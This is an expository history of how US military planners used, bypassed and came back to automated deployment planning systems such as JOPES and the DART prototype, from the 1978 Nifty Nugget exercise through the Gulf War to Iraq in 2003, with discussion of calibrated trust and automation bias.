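# How military planners came to trust, check and override automated planning systems

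## Deployment plans, planning software and the meaning of trust

Deployment planning settles which military units go to a theatre of operations, in what order, by what transport and by what date. In the US military it produces an operation plan (OPLAN), the full written plan for an operation, and a supporting database called the time-phased force and deployment data (TPFDD). Each line of the database is a movement requirement, which lists one unit or load with its origin, destination and dates. During Operation Desert Shield, the build-up before the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army alone selected nearly 300,000 troops and over a million tons of equipment and supplies to send to Saudi Arabia, according to *Army Experiences with Deployment Planning in Operation Desert Shield* (Stucker and Kameny, 1993), a study by the research organisation RAND.

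Military staffs have used computers to plan deployments since the 1960s. For most of that time, the computers stored plans that people had written and helped work out whether there was enough transport. Some newer programs draft the plans themselves. At each stage, staffs have had to decide when to act on a program's output, who should check it first, and what to do when it is wrong.

### One unit's route into a theatre

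The President and the Secretary of Defense decide whether to send forces. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, working through the Joint Staff, passes the task to a theatre commander and allots forces and transport for it. The theatre commander becomes the supported commander, who sets the requirements and priorities that the other commands must support. The services (the Army, the Navy and so on) supply the units. US Transportation Command, or USTRANSCOM, plans and runs their movement by air, sea and land.

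Suppose a theatre commander needs a battalion of Marine engineers, and no theatre command already has one. The U.S. Marine Corps sets out the current procedure in *Marine Corps Force Deployment Planning and Execution* (2026). The Marine headquarters serving that theatre first enters a line in the database with an identifying number and the type of force needed, but no named unit. If the request is for a real operation rather than a plan, the Joint Staff asks the services which units could fill it, and the Secretary approves the choice. When planners add a particular battalion's identification code to the line, it describes a named unit with a home base and a load.

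The battalion's chain of command then fills in the cargo details. The joint systems recognise six levels of detail. The first gives only total passengers and total tons or volume. The Marine Corps requires the fourth, which gives the length, width and height of each type of equipment, before a unit's entry goes forward. The command must also confirm that the entry contains no fatal data errors, that the unit is ready and has received its alert, and that the carriers know about any hazardous cargo. The entry then goes back up through the Marine headquarters to the supported commander for validation, the formal confirmation that the requirement is correct and ready to schedule.

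USTRANSCOM assigns aircraft or ships only after that. The planners aim for a three-day arrival window for units travelling by air and a seven-day window for those travelling by sea. If the engineers fly and the earliest acceptable day is the twentieth after the deployment starts, they must land by the twenty-second, because the window includes its first day. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Deployment and Redeployment Operations* (2018), count a unit as integrated only when the receiving commander has control of it and it can do its assigned mission. To reach that point after landing, the engineers still have to collect their equipment, reassemble and travel onward.

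The meaning of "validation" varies. Stucker and Kameny, describing the system of 1990, used it for confirmation by unit and force commanders, who in effect promised that their people and cargo would arrive at the right port on the right day with only the load they had listed. The Marine Corps now calls the providing side's confirmation "verification" and keeps "validation" for the supported commander's. In both usages, the data depends on the word of a responsible person who can be wrong.

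Staffs did this work on two timetables in 1990. In peacetime they did deliberate planning. The Chairman assigned a task, the theatre staff compared several courses of action (COAs), or possible ways to carry out the mission, and the commander chose one. The staff then built the full plan and its database, simulated the moves until they looked feasible, and sent the plan up for review. After that, the supporting commands wrote their own plans. For a less serious contingency, the staff could stop at an outline. Crisis planning compressed much the same reasoning into days and ended with troops boarding aircraft. The staff adapted an existing plan, or wrote a new one if none fitted.

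In both cases the procedures assumed a finished, stable database before the first unit moved. Exercises did too, and seldom included a commander who changed his priorities or a unit that arrived at the port with more equipment than it had declared. So the officers who would later have to judge the software had mostly seen it work on problems that did not change.

### Nifty Nugget and the origin of JOPES

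The joint deployment systems grew out of a failed exercise. In October 1978, 24 military commands and 30 civilian agencies spent 21 days simulating the reinforcement of Europe. Air Force Magazine's *Up From Nifty Nugget* (1983) describes a paper-and-computer exercise in which no troops or supplies moved. *So Many, So Much, So Far, So Fast* (Matthews and Holt, 1995), an official history of USTRANSCOM in the Gulf War, reports that military and civilian participants could not agree on what "mobilization" meant. The scenario required 200,000 to 500,000 more soldiers than the Pentagon could locate. In the simulation, most of the 400,000 American troops in the theatre died in the first few weeks because the United States could not resupply them with ammunition. In one case, airlift staff received 27 validated requests to move the same unit to 27 different places.

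The casualty count matters less here than the fact that all 27 requests had passed the formal human check, evidently without anyone comparing them with one another.

The Joint Chiefs responded in 1979 by creating the Joint Deployment Agency, which developed the Joint Deployment System. According to Air Force Magazine, the system's main function was to match the movement of units towards ports and air bases with the timetables of the ships and aircraft due to collect them. In a second exercise, in November 1980, commanders sent one computer in the military's worldwide command network so many queries about the readiness and location of units that it moved the queries into a storage buffer. Technicians took twelve hours to retrieve the information, by which time it was useless. By 1983, however, a Reagan administration official told the magazine that "those kinds of problems are behind us now,"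 referring to the earlier confusion over airlift and sealift.

Part of the trouble lay outside the software. Matthews and Holt point out that the agency had no authority to make other commands keep their databases current or meet deadlines. A presidential commission recommended a single transport command in 1986, and President Reagan ordered one in April 1987. The new command, USTRANSCOM, absorbed the agency and its system. But its founding document limited its authority mainly to wartime, and in peacetime the services' transport commands carried on much as before.

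The military now had two planning systems, developed by different teams with incompatible file structures. The Joint Operation Planning System served deliberate planning, and the Joint Deployment System served crises and the movement itself. A conversion program carried the deployment database from the first to the second. Since 1981 the Pentagon had been trying to merge them into the Joint Operation Planning and Execution System, or JOPES. The first version arrived in November 1989, nine months before Iraq invaded Kuwait, and put a common interface over two systems that stayed separate. Its supporters had advertised an integrated system for years, and Stucker and Kameny judged that the gap between promise and product made it extremely difficult for commanders and planners to know what to expect from it.

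JOPES has lasted. In June 2026 the U.S. Marine Corps still required it for operational deployments, with a replacement planned.

### Five jobs for planning software

Planning software can store a plan, check it, simulate it, schedule it or write it. An officer who speaks of trusting "the system" may mean trusting it to do any of these jobs, and each requires a different kind of review.

Storing is the simplest of these, and the rest depend on it. A stored entry is only as accurate as its last update, so the reviewer has to check whether the unit still has the listed cargo and whether the date is still right. The design of the database can make this harder. The Joint Deployment System could show planned and actual events side by side only for a few items, such as departure and arrival times. If a unit shipped only part of its load, the operator had to change the plan to match, and anyone who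 opened the file later would see no sign of the discrepancy.

A checking program compares entries with a set of rules or with another list. Marine planners, for example, can use the Joint Capabilities Requirements Manager to compare a deployment database with the list of forces that the Secretary has authorised. This comparison can reveal an unapproved unit, but not an approved unit bound for the wrong port. The reviewer therefore needs to know which errors the rules cover and must look for the others unaided. For instance, a test that checks one entry at a time could pass all 27 of the Nifty Nugget requests.

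Planners use simulation to check transportation feasibility, meaning whether the available aircraft, ships and ports can deliver the forces by the dates in the plan. In 1990 the supported commander's staff ran a program called the Transportation Feasibility Estimator. It simulated moving the listed troops and cargo using only the transport that the Chairman had allotted to that plan, and showed which loads would be late and why, such as too few aircraft or an overloaded port. The planners then changed the sequence and ran the program again. USTRANSCOM later repeated the simulation with more sophisticated models.

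A person must check a simulation's assumptions, and the most dangerous ones may concern things outside the plan. A Defense Department review of Nifty Nugget, quoted in Air Force Magazine, found that when several regional plans had to run at once, they needed many more aircraft than anyone could supply. A simulation of any one of those plans, with its own allotment of aircraft, could have shown that it was feasible.

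Scheduling assigns requirements to particular aircraft and ships on particular days. The Joint Deployment System helped the transport commands match what had to move against their own data on vehicles, crews and routes. A reviewer of the schedule is concerned with whether the aircraft and the cargo will both be at the airfield, and with who has the authority to decide which units arrive late when there is too little transport. A late battalion may change what the commander can do. Under the 1990 rules, only the supported commander could decide on changes that affected the concept of operations.

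Writing a plan means proposing the course of action, the forces and the sequence of tasks. JOPES did none of this in 1990. When a program does, the reviewer must still make all the earlier checks and must also judge whether the plan addresses the mission and what it leaves out, which is harder. Omissions are difficult to see. When a staff writes a plan, its members usually remember the options they rejected, and a commander can ask about them. A reviewer of a program's finished draft may be unable to find out what was rejected unless the program keeps a usable record of the alternatives.

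### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on a system's output, however the user feels about it. A transport officer who books aircraft using the cargo weights in the database relies on those weights, even if she complains every day that units get them wrong.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is on the task at hand. For example, if a simulator has predicted a port's monthly tonnage well but its daily tonnage poorly, a planner with calibrated trust would accept the monthly figure but call the port to check the figure for a particular day. Planners need experience of the system in the conditions in which they will rely on it to make this kind of judgement. Exercises built around a stable database could not give staffs much experience of using the system in a crisis, when the plan kept changing.

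People can rely on automated advice too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on it more than its accuracy warrants. For example, a staff officer sees the word "feasible" on the screen and forwards the plan, although a message on his desk reports two berths closed at the arrival port. Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice that is reliable enough to deserve use. A staff shows this aversion if it finds one absurd route in its scheduling program's output and goes back to the whiteboard for everything, when the program's schedules would have delivered more units on time overall. To identify either error, an observer has to know how accurate the advice was as well as how people responded to it, and accuracy is the hardest figure to get for most military planning systems.

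Heavy use of a system therefore does not prove that its users trust it. In 1990, the planning community complained throughout Desert Shield that JOPES was of little use, especially in the early stages. They used it anyway because, as Stucker and Kameny observed, it was the only conduit for much of the detailed cargo and movement data that commanders and transport managers needed. Planners also use systems because they are ordered to. A Marine planner who enters a deployment in JOPES today is complying with a directive, whatever she thinks of the software. The commanders who swamped the network computer in 1980 badly needed to know where their units were, but that does not show that they believed the answers they got.

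Complaints are imperfect evidence too. Stucker and Kameny attributed much of the early criticism of JOPES to planners' unfamiliarity with a fast operation that had no finished plan, though they also found plenty of real faults. Planners also communicated outside the software, by secure telephone, in text conferences over the command network and in face-to-face meetings, so a count of database transactions misses many of the times someone doubted an entry and asked a colleague. Better evidence comes from cases in which people had to choose between sources, such as when a database entry and a telephone report disagreed and a staff officer had to book aircraft based on one or the other.

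## Why commanders bypassed the deployment database, and what brought them back

In August 1990, many of the officers moving the first American forces to Saudi Arabia bypassed JOPES and used telephones, typed messages and a priority list that staff retyped by hand. By the end of the month many were returning to JOPES, partly because their commanders insisted and partly because the workarounds had become burdensome.

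Commanders had also decided not to use JOPES for the invasion of Panama in December 1989, when the system was a month old. Matthews and Holt trace that decision to the start of planning in highly restricted security channels inside Military Airlift Command, the Air Force command that flew the military's long-range transport aircraft. General Hansford Johnson, who led both that command and USTRANSCOM, said later that he was new and had not appreciated the need for JOPES. His airlift staff had no interest in advising him to involve USTRANSCOM.

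Panama was an unusually easy deployment to run without a shared database. Military Airlift Command carried almost the whole force, and the move was also well planned. Hamilton's Army staff college thesis, *The VII Corps Deployment to Saudi Arabia* (1993), names Panama as the only major contingency he found in which planners had carefully designed the deployment. But because the planners had bypassed the database, nobody had yet run a real operation on JOPES when Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990.

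### The draft plan and its database

US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, began rewriting its regional plan in the autumn of 1989. Its commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, believed that Iraq had replaced the Soviet Union as the main threat there. In July 1990 his staff tested the draft in a simulated war, Internal Look. The simulation put American forces in their battle positions on day 17 and skipped the surge of aircraft and ships needed to get them there. Even so, the simulated airborne troops holding the Saudi ports and refineries suffered nearly 50 percent casualties. USTRANSCOM's planners called the draft "not transportation feasible," and the worst shortage was of ships.

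The draft also assumed 30 days of warning, 20 of them before Iraq attacked Kuwait, but there was none. By the draft's timetable, the deployment was already two to three weeks late when it started on 7 August. The Joint Chiefs had not issued a warning order, and without one USTRANSCOM had no authority to move aircraft and loading equipment into place or to offer Schwarzkopf other ways of transporting his force.

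The deployment database for the draft plan was in worse condition than the plan itself. It listed equipment that the services had retired years earlier, left out the most modern equipment, and scheduled moves by units that no longer existed. The services would normally have corrected such errors at conferences. Stucker and Kameny note that Central Command had scheduled those conferences for November 1990 and February 1991.

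For the first 96 hours, Schwarzkopf kept the planning within a small circle. Generals settled matters by telephone and sometimes put them in writing afterward. They made many of the major decisions before anyone could have entered the relevant data into a computer, so even a flawless JOPES would have lagged days behind those decisions.

People who tried to use the system often could not. On 10 August Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, asked the Joint Staff for permission to request airlift by ordinary message. The command complained that JOPES "is not responsive to our urgent needs" and had locked its operators out. The computer at Forces Command, the Army headquarters that chose which US-based units would go, was often overloaded. Central Command sent some of its trained operators to Saudi Arabia ahead of their workstations, which arrived 30 days later. The satellite link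 was then too slow, and most of the command's entries still came from its home base in Florida.

Meanwhile the requirements kept changing. Between 13 and 16 August the 82nd Airborne Division fell from first to twentieth in the order of movement, and on one day that week Central Command changed its airlift priorities seven times. Bossert, in *Strategic Airlift Inefficiencies from Desert Shield/Storm to Vigilant Warrior*, reports that the forecast lift for the first seven units grew by 60 percent in two days. Some early requests were three times what the airlift command said it could carry. The command's own planning figures were also optimistic. On average only 67 percent of its C-5s, the largest transports, were available to fly, and average loads ran 12 to 40 percent below the planned weights. Even with a correct list of units and cargo, planners using those figures would have produced an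 unrealistic timetable.

The units and officers who could have used JOPES but preferred not to are better evidence of distrust than the operators who could not log in.

### One airlifter an hour

According to General Johnson, the first units to move, the 1st Tactical Fighter Wing and the 82nd Airborne, had never used JOPES in a real operation, did not want to, and didn't. Because of what he called this "lack of faith," the commanders stopped trying to match each aircraft to a listed load and chose to move the forces first and update the database later. They sent transports to Langley Air Force Base, Fort Bragg and a few other places at a rate of one an hour. When a C-141 or C-5 taxied up, the ground crew loaded whoever and whatever was there, and the aircraft left for Saudi Arabia. People kept entering data into JOPES, but nobody used it to direct the aircraft.

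Commanders had good reason to bypass the database in the first days. Iraqi troops stood on the Saudi border, and nobody knew whether they would cross it. The 82nd keeps a brigade packed, inventoried and ready to leave at short notice, and almost any planeload from that brigade would have been useful in the desert. Waiting for a clean database would have delayed the deployment until late August.

However, the method had no natural stopping point. The airlift command kept trying to finish moving the 82nd's ready brigade, but the division kept adding things. Johnson joked that he would know the move was complete when the chamber of commerce from the neighbouring town turned up to be loaded. He did not blame the division, which was heading into an uncertain situation and wanted more support than its planned package contained. Schwarzkopf concluded afterwards that all units, including those the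 Army called light, had needed more lift than the planning process predicted. But aircraft were scarce, so an extra load for one unit delayed another.

Some flights achieved nothing. One aircraft went to Oklahoma for a medical unit that was not ready to leave. At Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina, two chartered airliners arrived, but there were only enough passengers for one of them. The other had flown in empty from Paris and went back empty. At other airfields, nobody knew why an aircraft had come, or the load needed a different type of aircraft. In the first three days of September, the 101st Airborne Division cancelled 53 transport missions.

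Not all of these losses came from bypassing the database. The two airliners went to Shaw because someone had stated a requirement for them, so that waste came from relying on a bad entry. Matthews and Holt attribute much of the confusion to constant changes in priority and to the many users who could alter the data. They do not give totals for wasted flights by cause.

The loss of visibility is easier to trace to the bypass. Once units and the airlift command dealt with each other directly, Schwarzkopf and the Joint Staff could no longer see what remained to be moved. His staff fell back on the priority list, which was short enough to retype several times a day. The airlift command could use it to see what to carry next, but Stucker and Kameny point out that it could not show Schwarzkopf the consequences of changing his mind. If he wanted a tank brigade a week sooner, he could have quickly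 seen which other units would arrive late as a result only with a common database.

Bypassing JOPES also made it less useful to those who still used it. Each planeload that left outside the system made the database a little more out of date, so the next officer to consult it had more reason to use the telephone instead.

Senior officers did the same. Major General Vernon Kondra took over the airlift command's operations on 23 August and, by his own account, "went around" both JOPES and USTRANSCOM. He regarded them as another layer and called Central Command or European Command directly. Johnson commanded both USTRANSCOM and the airlift command, yet he recalled that when USTRANSCOM's staff passed on his order about which missions to fly first, they met extreme resistance from the airlift staff. He also said that Central Command's staff saw JOPES as a bureaucratic tool with no place in a real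 war.

Major General Malcolm Armstrong, who reviewed the deployment for the Joint Staff, attributed the problem to peacetime habits. Each service managed its own transport in peacetime with systems older than USTRANSCOM, and when people had trouble with JOPES, they went back to the systems they used every day. Those systems lacked the information needed to run a wartime deployment, but that was not obvious to people who had to fill a plane by evening.

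### Freezing the database

USTRANSCOM and Central Command first sent messages and telephoned to remind everyone of the procedures. USTRANSCOM also sent out people who knew the system, and its team had reached Central Command's Florida headquarters by 10 August. The team found a general plan that named a few combat forces and was otherwise what Stucker and Kameny describe as mostly a wish list. Other experts went to Forces Command and the supporting commands, where they used the system alongside local staff and corrected entries.

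In mid-August Central Command began to freeze the database every day. During a freeze, nobody else was allowed to change an entry unless Central Command authorised an exception. This kept the list stable long enough for airlift planners to schedule aircraft. It also made Central Command's version the authoritative one. Before the freeze, a planner who noticed that a unit's date had moved might not know whether the commander had changed his mind or a distant user had typed over the entry. But the freeze caused delays, since a unit whose plans had really changed had to get the change approved or wait.

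JOPES was back online on 24 August, according to Matthews and Holt. Stucker and Kameny date the first really useful database to the end of the month. It showed the size of the operation, the order in which units would arrive, how much transport they would need and what had already moved. The teams had built it in 15 to 20 days.

Nobody can say how much the freeze contributed to the recovery, because the experts, the single authority and the corrected data all arrived within about two weeks, while the first rush of airborne troops was ending and the commanders' intentions were becoming clearer. The freeze also did not stop all unauthorised changes, which a USTRANSCOM officer told Matthews in 1994 had remained a problem throughout the deployment.

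Kondra took up his post one day before JOPES came back, so he probably did much of his bypassing after the system was working again. He soon decided that operating outside JOPES and USTRANSCOM "was a dumb way to do business." From then on, he took problems with Central Command to USTRANSCOM and told the staff there to fix them, since that was what they were paid for. He changed his mind because he had learned the drawbacks of working without this division of labour; he never said that the software had become pleasant to use.

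### Validation and the telephone

Even after the database became usable, airlift planners still had to know whether a unit would really be at the airfield. JOPES procedures required each unit to validate its movement requirement five days before departure. The planners would then extract the entry, assign an aircraft and return the schedule to the system three days before the flight. A battalion leaving on the 20th would confirm its passengers and cargo on the 15th and see its aircraft in the database on the 17th.

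Both the airlift command and the units had wanted a rule like this. The command asked for firm requirements five days ahead so that it could use its aircraft efficiently. The units wanted nearly as much notice so that their soldiers could get ready and still have a free day with their families. Exercises had never seriously tested the rule. Stucker and Kameny found that in August few units could say five days ahead what they would take. They were receiving people and equipment until they boarded, and some decided on their own to bring much more than they had declared. A unit running late could not easily arrange for another to take its slot, and the airlift command could not produce a schedule and return it in two days.

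So about two days before a unit's listed departure, a planner from the airlift command phoned the unit to ask whether it would be ready and at the right airfield on time. The planner also confirmed that an aircraft was coming. JOPES was supposed to send that notice through the military's automatic message network, but delivery often took six hours or more, which was too slow for a unit with 48 hours' notice.

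The phone call was a better check than the formal one because it came later, when the unit knew more, and reached someone who could answer follow-up questions. A caller could confirm that a battalion was ready, but Central Command still decided whether it was the right one to send. Unless someone then corrected the database, only the two people on the call knew what they had agreed.

Telephones also had limits. When the deployment from Europe began in November, the European military telephone system became so congested that some commands could barely use it between seven in the morning and eight at night. The Army's transport headquarters in Europe bought half a million dollars' worth of cellular phones, which worked well until other organisations did the same and overloaded the cellular network too.

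Forces Command used a slower method to check its data. It entered the data for most US-based Army units itself, because some had no terminal and others had nobody skilled enough to use one. It tried to hold each entry back until it had settled the dates with both the unit and USTRANSCOM, so a move had often been negotiated by telephone, fax and e-mail before it appeared in the database. This made the entries more accurate, but anyone who relied on JOPES alone would have learned of a move later than the people who had arranged it.

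Reporting what had left was harder still. The procedures required Forces Command to confirm which troops and cargo had boarded which aircraft, but it could not put people at every departure airfield and soon fell behind. Schwarzkopf gave the job to USTRANSCOM, and the airlift command sent members of its inspection teams to the loading points. At first many of the soldiers boarding did not know the line number that linked them to their entry in JOPES, so units had to be told to learn it. The inspectors telephoned their reports to headquarters, where someone typed them in. After a few days a software patch let the inspectors enter the information through the airlift command's control system, which passed it to JOPES.

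### The second deployment, from Europe

On 8 November President Bush announced a second, larger deployment, including the Army's VII Corps from Germany. This time planners had a working database and a few weeks to prepare. USTRANSCOM also sent European Command a prototype of DART, a new planning tool that could find missing or inconsistent entries, which JOPES could hardly do. The people who made mistakes that autumn were experienced and were trying to use the system properly.

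The joint headquarters at European Command and the Army headquarters beneath it were both preparing the database, and each took a copy. European Command entered dates and locations that it had agreed with the other commands. The Army headquarters entered the units, their origins, when they would be available and what they would carry. European Command finished first and sent its version back to the local JOPES computer. The Army headquarters then loaded its version onto the same machine, which erased all of European Command's changes.

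Luck limited the damage, because the Army had made most of the additions and far more would have disappeared if the two had finished in the opposite order. Stucker and Kameny stress that European Command was one of the more experienced organisations. Any user with permission to write to the database could wipe out another's work this way, and checking one's own entries gave no protection. Staff became so wary that when DART showed them an error, they corrected it in DART and again separately in JOPES, because they feared that copying the data across would overwrite good records. A new version of JOPES, installed in December, let users recover lost records from a log of transactions and print reports of what had changed. Installing it shut the system down for most of a day in the middle of the deployment.

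The cargo estimates were better but not exact. The first version of the database used standard figures for each type of unit, because some equipment inventories in Europe were out of date. The Army then had its units count and measure what they owned, which included many modified and non-standard vehicles. They recorded the results in a newer Army cargo system that had no direct link to JOPES in Europe, so staff retyped everything by hand, which took five days. The early estimates still differed from the cargo that actually moved by about 1 million square feet of deck space, or 5 to 10 percent. Nobody had a good estimate of the error in the August figures, so it is impossible to say how much the counting helped.

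An assumption about dates did more harm than the measurements did. Before the announcement, planners had asked USTRANSCOM whether it could move two heavy divisions, an armoured cavalry regiment and their support from Germany by 15 January 1991. It replied that it could, given a certain number of aircraft and ships. Everyone then described the move as feasible. But USTRANSCOM had assumed an immediate start, and the units could not begin moving until several weeks later. Many of the cargoes arrived several weeks after 15 January. The calculation may have been sound for the question as USTRANSCOM understood it. To catch the error, somebody had to pass the assumed start date up the chain of command along with the answer.

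The corps in Germany had no contingency plan for leaving Europe, and Hamilton writes that it at first discounted the importance of planning and managing its transport. When the move to the ports began to falter, the commander of the US Army in Europe told his own staff to take over the planning and management. Putting one headquarters in charge was part of the remedy, as it had been in August.

### Schwarzkopf's order and Johnson's remedy

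People were still travelling outside the database in the last weeks of the war. On 16 February 1991 Schwarzkopf told his subordinate commanders that his force had grown by 71,800 in a month, to 525,920, and that a fifth of the increase, about 14,360 people, had never appeared in the deployment database. His headquarters had not planned for them and could not see them. He wrote that "some enterprising individuals" were "finding ways to get to the war by any means."

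The unplanned arrivals made up less than 3 percent of the whole force but a fifth of the newest arrivals. Schwarzkopf imposed a ceiling of 530,000, which left room for about 4,000 more people. He also ordered that every unit and individual coming to the theatre have an entry in the database, and that USTRANSCOM carry no one without one. The August freeze had controlled who could change the database. The new order gave people who disliked JOPES a practical reason to use it, because their troops could not get a seat on an aircraft without an entry.

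By then Central Command's director of operations had become an advocate of JOPES. He credited it with making the deployment possible, but asked for more terminals, high-speed printers and trained operators at the airfields. Stucker and Kameny also concluded that the deployment would have taken substantially longer without JOPES. This is plausible, since nothing else gave so many headquarters a common view of the move, but there was no similar deployment without JOPES to compare it with.

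Johnson thought that people who said they could do without such a system were fooling themselves. He added that the receiving commander had to make clear decisions early, validate them and freeze the list from time to time. His main remedy was practice: "Train, train, train, use, use, use." He thought the people who would need JOPES in a war should use it in peacetime, so they would not have to learn it while the aircraft were waiting.

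Stucker and Kameny recommended much the same, while warning that it might be difficult. Their further reason was that JOPES already contained useful tools that few people used. These tools could estimate a force's transport needs from standard unit types before anyone had chosen the actual units. They went unused largely because so few people had learned to plan and deploy a large force with the system at the same time. Most headquarters waited until all the detailed entries were in, so they could not give even a rough total in the weeks when it would have helped most.

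Practice would not have fixed every problem, such as one headquarters overwriting another's file. Johnson also could not require it, because USTRANSCOM had limited authority in peacetime. The regional commanders had shown little interest themselves. Since 1989 they had held only one conference to refine a deployment database, and it was for the Pacific.

### Somalia, Haiti and Kuwait

Three operations in the next four years tested whether the habits of late 1990 had lasted. Bossert, an Air Force captain, compared these operations with Desert Shield.

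| Operation | Plan and database at the start | Transport planners involved early? | Trained JOPES operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert Shield, 1990 | Draft plan, uncorrected database | No | Too few |
| Somalia, 1992–93 | Neither | Yes | Too few |
| Haiti, 1994 | Two plans; database for the peaceful landing unfinished | No | Too few |
| Kuwait, 1994 | Both, but for a far larger war | Yes | Too few |

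The Somalia operation moved about 5 percent as much cargo as the Gulf War. Planners had two and a half weeks to prepare, and the airlift commander visited the country before the first troops landed. In the first 18 days, his aircraft used 91 percent of the cargo capacity of Somalia's airfields. But planners still had the same problems with JOPES. The main Army unit, the 10th Mountain Division, had neither the staff nor the equipment to enter its own data, so another headquarters did it. This led to confusion and duplicated work, and aircraft again flew to collect cargo that never appeared. After Somalia, USTRANSCOM began holding conferences to correct the regional commanders' databases and check whether their plans were feasible, one of the things Johnson had found missing in 1990.

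In Haiti, the military had prepared one plan for an invasion by paratroopers and another for a peaceful landing. USTRANSCOM had warned that the airlift would need four days to switch between them. It got two hours, because the Haitian rulers gave way while 61 aircraft were already in the air. The database for the peaceful landing was unfinished and left out toilets, tents, cots, food and water for the people running the airfield. Four hundred of them slept on the floor of an airline terminal. Within days the controllers had aircraft arriving in 15-minute slots, although one planner said it took two weeks to straighten out the airlift as a whole.

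Kuwait is the most telling of the three cases because the problem was nearly the same as in 1990. In October 1994 Iraq moved troops towards the border again, and this time Central Command had a finished plan and a database. One airlift planner described the plan as built for "World War III," and the staff struggled to cut it down to a deployment of some 33,000 troops. As in 1990, some of the listed units had been disbanded. It took 30 days to get a team of JOPES specialists to the Gulf. Users could still enter requests without central control, and six chartered flights worth $1.5 million were cancelled because of invalid entries. An officer at the Army's lessons-learned centre told Bossert that "no one knows how to use JOPES" and that nobody wanted to take responsibility for it.

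Bossert blames the airlift's customers for most of this, and his sources lean towards the airlift side. But a division that deploys only once every few years has reason to spend its training time on other things, and several of his witnesses called the system slow and cumbersome. All three airlifts succeeded, but by 1994 the military had lost the two emergency measures that had done most to restore order in August 1990: expert help close to the users and a single authority over changes. The transport planners' early involvement and the new conferences were changes to routine and lasted better, though a headquarters could still leave the transport planners out, as one did for Haiti.

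### The planned flow for Iraq in 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the Pentagon's leaders set aside the planned deployment flow, in which forces would have moved in a fixed sequence, and released them in batches under separate orders. Time described Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld going through one of these, Deployment Order No. 177, nearly every day. It was a series of documents, each 10 to 20 pages long, that specified when, how and where battalions, carrier groups and fighter wings would go.

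Rumsfeld defended the slower release on television after the war had begun. He said the President had wanted the forces to flow in over time to support diplomacy at the United Nations, and that everything the commanders had asked for was arriving or on its way. Rumsfeld and General Richard Myers, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, denied having cut the ground force below what General Tommy Franks, the commander of the operation, had requested. Franks said that he was on plan and had not asked for more troops.

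Some officers disagreed. One senior officer said that adjusting the timetable was understandable in theory but ignored the physical limits on moving an army and preparing it to fight. Heavy equipment takes weeks to arrive, so a commander who finds himself short cannot make up the lost time. Approving units in batches drew a related objection. A planned flow ties a tank battalion to the truck and fuel companies that keep it moving, and someone who delays the trucks to keep a batch small may not see how that affects the tanks.

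The argument became mixed up with a second one, over troop numbers. After Baghdad fell, Rumsfeld cancelled the deployment of another 50,000 combat troops. Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the ground forces, had been counting on them to secure the country. That decision may have mattered more than anything in the deployment orders, but it is poor evidence about whether Rumsfeld should have set the planned flow aside, because he could have made it just as easily with the flow in force.

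The Joint Staff's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM Strategic Lessons Learned* (2004) contains evidence for both sides. It lists deployment planning and execution among four capabilities that fell short. The Joint Staff concluded that senior leaders should have had better options and that the process should have adjusted more easily to political decisions and diplomatic clearances. That supports Rumsfeld's complaint that the standard process did not give a political leader enough choice. But the Joint Staff also found the tracking of units on the move inadequate. Officials had decided late on mobilising reserve units, partly because their tools could not show the units' status, and the delay had compressed the timetable and made the flow harder to manage. The Third Infantry Division, which sent nearly 20,000 people, named training, experience and automation among its own difficulties early in the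 operation.

These findings don't show whether the planned flow would have delivered a better-balanced force, but they do distinguish the case from August 1990, when users abandoned a database that was out of date and often inaccessible. In 2003 the Secretary had the authority to overrule the plan and a reason that no deployment database could have included. He still needed to know how each delay would affect the units that followed. The Joint Staff recommended that future war games include the deployment phase, with too few aircraft and ships and some countries refusing access. Internal Look had skipped that phase in July 1990.

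## How DART worked and what it contributed to the Gulf War

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, was the software prototype that reached European Command in November 1990. It ran on a Sun workstation and held a copy of the deployment database, which planners could search, correct and test against the available aircraft and ships. Other military systems could already do most of this, but slowly. JOPES users entered and edited most data one line at a time, and planners often needed days to change a plan in response to a transport simulation. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack complained in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (1992) that building or changing a plan's database often took longer than the crisis.

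The accounts closest to the war describe DART as a useful editing and checking tool that arrived after the first deployment. It later became famous, however, as the program that had repaid 30 years of spending on artificial intelligence.

### From research proposal to prototype

On 18 May 1990, eleven weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published a proposal by US Air Force Major Stephen Cross for research on crisis planning. DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory were setting up a joint programme on planning and scheduling software. *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996) dates the programme's three phases from 1989 to 1998 and puts total funding at about $66 million. University groups did the basic research, industrial laboratories combined the results, and contractors built demonstrations for military users. DART was the first of these demonstrations, and later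 ones included programs that generated plans.

The developers had conceived DART as a testbed for new ideas, but during Desert Shield USTRANSCOM gave them several urgent needs to meet, and they spent the autumn building an operational tool instead. USTRANSCOM wrote down what the software should do while they were building it. It issued its concept of operations for DART on 30 October 1990 and a functional specification on 10 November. The test plan, the test results and the users' manual are all dated 16 November.

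Sources give different dates for DART's first use. Matthews and Holt report that USTRANSCOM sent the prototype to European Command in November 1990. Berliner and colleagues put its use at both commands in the winter of 1990–91, and popular accounts often give 1991. These dates can all be right if they refer to different events: the prototype's arrival, the months in which planners used it, and the first numbered version, whose manual is dated March 1991. The start of the programme itself is just as unclear. The contractor Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), which helped build DART, also ran the programme's shared software and data service. According to BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), the contract for that service took effect on 5 December 1990, when the prototype was already in Europe.

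Whichever date is correct, DART arrived too late to help with the confused deployments of August. It could affect only the second deployment and the planning that followed.

The fullest account of how DART worked dates from December 1992, after several further versions, and mixes working features with planned ones. For example, Berliner and colleagues write in the main text that planners could change cargo details down to the fourth level, but list that feature as pending in the appendix. The wartime prototype probably did less than the system they describe.

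### Loading the database and finding bad entries

An operator began by copying a plan's database from the mainframe that held the JOPES files. The operator then converted it to a format the workstation could read and transferred it on magnetic tape, on floppy disks or over a direct link. Later the operator could fetch just the changes. This left two copies of the plan, and a correction to one did not appear in the other until someone transferred it.

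In DART's editor, a planner first retrieved a set of movement requirements, such as every Army unit flying from one airfield in the second week. The planner chose conditions from menus, and the program turned them into a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. Planners could read the query to check that they had asked for what they meant.

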